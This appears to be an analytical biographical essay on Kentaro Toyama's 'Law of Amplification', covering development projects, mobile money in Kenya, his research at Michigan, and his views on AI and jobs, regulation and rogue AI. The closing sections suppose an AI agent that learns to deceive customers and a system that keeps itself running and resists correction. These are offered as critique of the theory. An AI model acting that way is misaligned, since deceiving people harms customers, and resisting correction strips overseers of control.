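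In *If technology is not the answer, what is?*, Virginia Eubanks (2011), a writer on technology and poverty, questioned the priority Toyama gave to intent. He had described technology, institutions, policies and systems as the visible tip of an iceberg, with "individual and societal intent and capacity" as the larger part below. This reminded Eubanks of Marx's theory in reverse, since Marx held that ideas rest on material conditions. Toyama acknowledged that upbringing and social structures shape motivation, and he blamed those structures rather than the poor. If social structures do shape motivation, institutions and policies help produce the intent he placed beneath them.

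### Whether anyone can falsify the thesis

The economist Jenny Aker cited a project in Niger in which mobile phones had improved adult literacy. Toyama answered that the phones had supplemented an intensive eight-month course run by the charity Catholic Relief Services, so they had amplified a good programme. This is a fair reading of the project, but it also shows a weakness in his argument. Anyone who looks for intent and capacity only after seeing the result can make the thesis fit, because every successful project involves some capable people and every failed one lacks something.

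On his website, Toyama calls the theory "predictive". To test it, researchers would need to measure institutions' capacity first, then give the same technology to strong and weak ones. The theory predicts that the strong ones would gain more, so equal gains or larger gains for the weak would count against it. Warschauer's findings on schools fit the prediction, though they do not come from such an experiment.

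Toyama told Bergstein that his laboratory had often compared people who had a technology with people who did not, and concluded that the technology helped. But the benefit also depended on the partners and local staff the laboratory had chosen. An ordinary controlled trial of this kind can show that a technology works with a good partner, but researchers must also vary the partner to learn whether it works without one.

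In the 2011 paper, Toyama made a testable prediction that mobile phones would continue to favour richer and more powerful people without large investments in people and institutions.

### Mobile money in Kenya

The strongest candidate for a counterexample is M-PESA, which the Kenyan phone company Safaricom launched in 2007. Customers deposit cash at a local shop and send money to one another by phone. Ignacio Mas, of the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation, described its success in the Boston Review forum. When it launched, only 19% of the population had access to a bank account, but half of Kenyan adults were using M-PESA three and a half years later.

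Mas gave four reasons. Safaricom advertised a purpose everybody understood, sending money home. Customers could use 20,000 locations, twenty times the number of bank branches. Shopkeepers helped new users, and people trusted the brand. Mas noted that none of these reasons was technological, but added that customers could not have relied on the transfers without instant electronic records. Toyama replied that M-PESA amplified an existing custom of sending money to relatives.

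He was right that the custom came first, but Safaricom had to build much of the capacity. It recruited thousands of shops to do work that banks had not done for most Kenyans. M-PESA supports the claim that technology needs capable institutions, but it also shows that a new technology can give a company a reason to create them.

It also counts against Toyama's prediction about inequality, at least for access. M-PESA's first customers were better off than most Kenyans, but use then spread quickly to the poor, and a World Bank blog later reported that 73% of adults used it. In a response, the economists William Jack and Tavneet Suri acknowledged that the poor had been slower to adopt M-PESA but found no sign in the data that it was leaving them behind or hurting them (Jack, Suri and colleagues, 2012).

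Whether M-PESA made poor people richer is less certain. In a later article in *Science*, Suri and Jack credited it with a substantial reduction in poverty. In *Is fin-tech the new panacea for poverty alleviation and local development?*, Bateman, Duvendack and Loubere (2019) call the analysis and its claims extremely problematic. *A close look at the long-term impacts of mobile money study* points out that Suri and Jack estimated the effect of having more M-PESA agents near a household, not of using the service. Even a real reduction in poverty would not show that the gap between rich and poor had narrowed, because the rich could have gained more.

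### The reception of Geek Heresy

Toyama recalls that when *Geek Heresy* appeared, most commentators still thought social media and mobile phones would change the world for the better. People in the technology industry criticised him for questioning this. Anand Giridharadas, reviewing the book in *The New York Times*, remarked that Toyama had the gall both to criticise his former boss, Bill Gates, and to dedicate the book to him. The book won the 2016 PROSE Award in Business, Finance & Management, according to its publisher, Hachette Book Group. The economist Chris Blattman, who had worked on a failed internet project during the dot-com boom, called Toyama a "kindred spirit".

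A less favorable Kirkus review, excerpted in The Texas Tribune's *The Bookshelf* (2015), called the argument "well-meaning but arid" and accused Toyama of using straw men, such as the belief that cheap laptops will save the developing world. Some influential people in the field came close to believing that, even if few general readers did. After the MIT debate, Toyama wrote on his blog that Negroponte seemed completely convinced that laptops alone could transform education.

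A reviewer in the Stanford Social Innovation Review welcomed the attack on "silver bullets" in *Geek Heresy*, but wanted a framework to replace them and insisted that technology, though not sufficient, is necessary for social change. Toyama had offered funders some rules in 2010, but they do not explain how to build a good institution where none exists. His answer in the book is to nurture people's aspirations, discernment and self-discipline, which he calls "intrinsic growth", and he gives examples such as Ashesi University, where he had taught. A reviewer in the Claremont Review of Books objected that he neglected the religious and moral traditions that had produced such qualities in the past. This objection concerns where good intentions come from, and the Law of Amplification could be true whether or not the objection is right.

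Toyama says the book broadly influenced people who work with technology for social good. He cites the World Bank's 2016 report *Digital Dividends* and talks on education by Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive.

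## The University of Michigan and public views on AI, since 2015

As *Geek Heresy* neared publication, Joyojeet Pal, a professor at the University of Michigan School of Information who had worked on the multiple-mouse project in Bangalore, wrote to Toyama, encouraging him to apply for a post there. Toyama joined the school in 2015, Hindi writes. According to Toyama's CV, he began as W.K. Kellogg Associate Professor of Community Information and has held the full professorship since 2018.

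He directed the school's residential master's programme from 2016 to 2019, while enrolment grew from about 100 students to nearly 300. He served on the executive committee of the university's faculty senate between 2020 and 2023. Toyama re-established the Ann Arbor chapter of the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) and served as its president. He co-edited the journal *Information Technologies and International Development* from 2012 to 2020.

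### Aspirations, race and maternal health

At Michigan, Toyama has spent much of his time on the human side of the amplification argument. Poverty Solutions, a university initiative, says he studies the social and institutional support that helps people and communities "become better versions of themselves".

Many development projects start from what planners think people lack. In his 2017 paper *From Needs to Aspirations in Information Technology for Development*, Toyama proposed starting instead from what people hope to achieve. This could help explain why computer schools survived among the Indian kiosks while farming and health services got little use. Someone who pays for a computer course probably hopes for a better job, so a project can amplify a motive that already exists. Toyama and Tsuyoshi Kano, a doctoral student, later studied people's hopes for IT careers in Bangladesh and asked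 whether those hopes could trigger development.

Aspirations can also mislead a designer. In 2009 Pal, Meera Lakshmanan and Toyama published *"My child will be respected"*, a study of how parents in rural India saw computers. If parents want computers for the status they bring, a project that follows their wishes may supply machines that do little for their children's education. Designers would still need to judge which hopes technology can help fulfil.

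A second line of research applies critical race theory to human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers and how to design for them. The theory grew out of American legal scholarship and treats racism as an ordinary part of institutions and daily life, not only as the prejudice of individuals. Ihudiya Finda Ogbonnaya-Ogburu, Angela D. R. Smith, Alexandra To and Toyama wrote *Critical Race Theory for HCI*, which won a Best Paper Award at CHI 2020, a leading HCI conference.

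This work bears on Virginia Eubanks's objection that Toyama had treated intent as the basis of institutions, when institutions actually shape intent. If racism is part of how institutions normally operate, a technology can amplify it even when nobody using the technology means harm. The Law of Amplification can accommodate this only if "intent" includes what an institution regularly does as well as what its members want.

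With Yan Chen and Ann Lin, Toyama also won a grant for a randomised field experiment comparing three ways of reducing prejudice against and among Muslim Arab Americans.

Toyama's work on maternal health began with studies in Pakistan. In a 2015 paper, he, Amna Batool and Samia Razaq looked for causes of maternal deaths that information technology could address. In 2020, he and other colleagues published a paper on patriarchy and spiritual healing. From 2018 to 2021, he led a $500,000 project on "digital street theater", which used storytelling to teach people about the health of mothers and children.

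Toyama also kept his ties to Digital Green, where he had been president of the board since 2012. His CV lists a $330,000 grant from the organisation for a randomised trial of video-based extension, with fellow investigators Baul, Karlan and Vasilaky. Random assignment protects a trial from some kinds of bias, but this trial was not independent of Digital Green, whose method it tested.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computer scientists, named Toyama a Fellow in its 2022 class for both advancing and criticising the use of digital technology to promote development and social justice. In 2025, ACM's special interest group on human-computer interaction, SIGCHI, gave him its Societal Impact Award and elected him to its Academy. The award recognises research excellence, practical impact and contributions to society (Hindi, 2025, *Kentaro Toyama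 earns ACM SIGCHI Societal Impact Award*). Toyama called SIGCHI "the conscience of computing research".

### AI and jobs

Toyama was speaking about AI well before ChatGPT. He co-chaired a workshop on AI for development in 2007, and in 2016 the BBC World Service interviewed him for a programme called *Do we need artificial intelligence?*

Toyama set out his first detailed argument about AI in the autumn of 2017, in an article for The Conversation titled *Will the AI jobs revolution bring about human revolt, too?* He recalled that as a doctoral student in computer vision, he had thought the field's grand challenge was software that could describe any picture in words, and he had not expected to live to see it. Two decades later, AI systems could increasingly do this, and were also translating, grading essays and writing news articles. He expected such systems to put lawyers, journalists and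 managers out of work.

He asked whether these people would rebel more successfully than the Luddites, who had resisted industrial machinery in 19th-century England. He argued that the Luddites failed because they were politically marginal and badly organised, had little public support by some accounts, and blamed the machines or their employers. Unemployed professionals, he thought, would have influential friends, know how to organise and persuade, and recognise that the real problem was an economic system that concentrates wealth and "whose pathologies technology merely amplifies". Toyama therefore saw a possible benefit in mass unemployment. He gave a similar warning about skilled jobs that December in a Michigan Public radio interview, *When artificial intelligence comes for white collar jobs, will people revolt?* (2017).

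The hope of a successful revolt is the weaker part of the argument. Managers and lawyers get much of their influence from their jobs, and they would lose it in mass unemployment. Professionals might also campaign to protect their own occupations without trying to change the wider system.

The article is also somewhat at odds with the Law of Amplification. Toyama had argued in 2010 that technology cannot replace missing human capacity, but AI that does a lawyer's work replaces the lawyer's capacity. The law still applies to the owner of the system, who already has money and wants more, and whose power to earn it grows. However, the owner no longer needs many capable employees to earn it.

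By January 2023 Toyama thought the singularity, which he defined as the moment when computers match and exceed human intelligence, was "on the horizon". He was one of five researchers who contributed to The Conversation's *AI and the future of work* (2023). He expected the effects to vary by occupation. People still watch human chess players, although a computer beat the world champion in 1997. But few readers care whether a person or a machine drew the picture beside a magazine article, so illustrators are less protected. He expected many fields to fall between these cases, like manufacturing, where machines do most of the work and some people supervise them or sell handmade goods. He predicted that creative workers with skills only humans have would become fewer but richer, and that the technology's owners would be the "new mega-rich".

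Other contributors were more hopeful about work. Mark Finlayson, a computer scientist at Florida International University, expected new jobs because people would have to correct language models' mistakes, and he noted that the models could not do fairly simple arithmetic. Models have since become far better at mathematics, which weakens his argument but does not rule out new kinds of work. Lynne Parker of the University of Tennessee welcomed wider access to creative tools but warned that people might lose important skills, especially in writing. Toyama made a version of this warning central to his own view three years later.

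### The call for regulation

In June 2023 Toyama discussed AI on the university's *Michigan Minds* podcast. He repeated his amplification argument and said he saw as many potential bad outcomes as good ones. According to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Challenges and opportunities for AI — and the need for regulation* (2023), he compared AI to nuclear power and said "we desperately need regulation", which was then "just beginning to happen".

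Toyama returned to the subject in January 2024 in *AI is here* (Susarla, Fiesler and Toyama, 2024), for which each of the three wrote a separate forecast for the year. He wrote that the release of ChatGPT had started a competition for "profit, glory and global supremacy". He expected deepfakes (realistic AI-generated images and videos) to harm individuals and democracies despite the first regulations. He thought AI assistants might soon hold whole conversations with one another on their users' behalf but "behind your back", and that some of these would go wrong. He also expected "new classes of AI calamities" that had been impossible five years earlier.

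Toyama thought the main weakness of deep learning was "generalized hard reasoning", such as deductive logic, and he predicted only "some headway" in 2024. Progress since then has gone well beyond that forecast.

He compared Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who had warned about AI while building more powerful versions of it, to arsonists who report their own fires and beg the authorities to restrain them. He most hoped for stronger national and international regulation, but did not specify what the rules should require.

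His own theory suggests why AI may be difficult to regulate. A law on AI, like the complaints website he had discussed in Boston Review, achieves little unless officials are willing and able to act on it. In 2017 he had also cited Marx's view that the wealthy co-opt the government in a capitalist society. If that is right, the companies that most need regulating will have considerable influence over the rules. Toyama hoped that unemployment would create the "political will" to contain inequality. That could lead to regulation, but only after much of the harm to workers had been done.

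### Lost effort and the threat to humanity

In the March 2026 university profile, Toyama was impressed by AI's progress and frightened about the future. He told Hindi that, "aside from the rogue AI-type scenarios" (generally, systems that escape human control or act against people's wishes), the worst aspect was people's failure to see that "getting everything we want is not a good thing". As an example, he said that people let ChatGPT write first drafts they ought to write themselves, and that "we lose something in not doing it ourselves".

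This goes further than the original amplification argument, because the tool gradually reduces the capacity it multiplies. Suppose a student's writing ability is 10 and an AI tool raises the result by half, to 15. If years of relying on the tool reduce the student's own ability to 6, the result with the tool is 9, less than the student could once do alone. A better tool that tripled the student's ability could hide the loss by raising the result to 18, but the student would still write worse alone than before.

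Toyama offered this as a judgement about what people should value, and he gave no measurements of lost skill. Leigh Linden's trials of computers as supplements to teachers and as replacements are relevant, but they tested classroom software, not writing tools. Whether AI weakens writing probably depends on how people use it, since a student who asks for criticism of a finished draft still writes the draft.

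Because of this concern, Toyama bans laptops and phones in some of his courses, gives quizzes on paper and emphasises discussion and debate.

In Hindi's summary, Toyama believes that AI's effects depend less on what machines become than on the moral choices people make. Toyama's own advice is to "try to become a better version of yourself", whatever happens in the world. He called this the source of his optimism, but admitted that it is hard to be optimistic about the planet's near future.

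Six months later he spoke to the public radio station WEMU about AI researchers' fears that AI could end humanity. According to the headline on the interview by MacGregor (2026), *W.K. Kellogg Professor at University of Michigan says AI threat to humanity*, he considers the threat "legitimate". This is the station's wording, and it doesn't show how likely he thinks such an outcome is or how soon it might come. It is compatible with what he said in March, when he set rogue AI aside, without dismissing it, to talk about another danger.

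### Whether amplification covers autonomous AI

The Law of Amplification is harder to apply to rogue AI because it describes tools that people use for their own purposes, while a rogue system may pursue a goal that nobody chose. Toyama came closest to discussing this in January 2024, when he wrote that some conversations between AI assistants would "go haywire — comically, tragically or both". He does not explain in his articles for The Conversation how amplification would apply to such a failure.

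The theory works well for deliberate misuse, such as when a fraudster makes a deepfake and AI makes the harmful intent more effective. It also explains much about careless development. Suppose a company trains an AI agent to increase sales, and the agent learns to deceive customers although no manager wanted this. The company intended to make money quickly and lacked the capacity to check what its agent had learned, and AI amplified both the ambition and the carelessness. Toyama's description of an all-out race between developers fits this reading.

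But the reading explains why the company released a badly tested agent better than it explains what the agent did. Nobody intended the deception, so technology had no such intent to amplify. A defender of the theory could reply that carelessness is also a human force, and that technology has amplified it whenever something goes wrong. That reply makes the theory very hard to refute, since somebody was careless, or at least ignorant, before almost every accident. Toyama's reply to Jenny Aker about mobile phones in Niger had the same weakness.

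A fairer test would be to give the same AI system to organisations already known to differ in how well they supervise such systems. If the well-run organisations reliably caught and corrected unwanted behaviour while the others did not, human capacity would still decide the outcome, as Toyama's theory predicts. If the system caused similar harm everywhere, even where capable, well-intentioned people took care, its behaviour would explain more of the outcome than theirs.

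Toyama's theory of amplification would fail more completely for a system that could keep itself running and resist correction. He held that technology could neither create intent nor replace missing human capacity, but such a system would do both. Improving people's intentions after its release would change little, although those intentions would have mattered when they decided whether to build and release it. The theory therefore applies best while people can still correct or switch off what they have made.

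On his website, Toyama says that technology amplifies human forces "for the most part", which allows for exceptions. That qualification is reasonable in a theory about village computers, where an exception affects one project. It is less reassuring for AI, because a single exception could do more harm than all the ordinary cases together. The theory could be right about nearly every use of AI, and the remaining risk could still be large.

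Toyama's advice about becoming a better person has the same limit. People who write their own first drafts can keep a skill that a chatbot might otherwise erode, but this does not make a company's AI agent safe. That depends on the choices of developers and governments, so Toyama's call for regulation addresses this danger better than his advice to individuals does.
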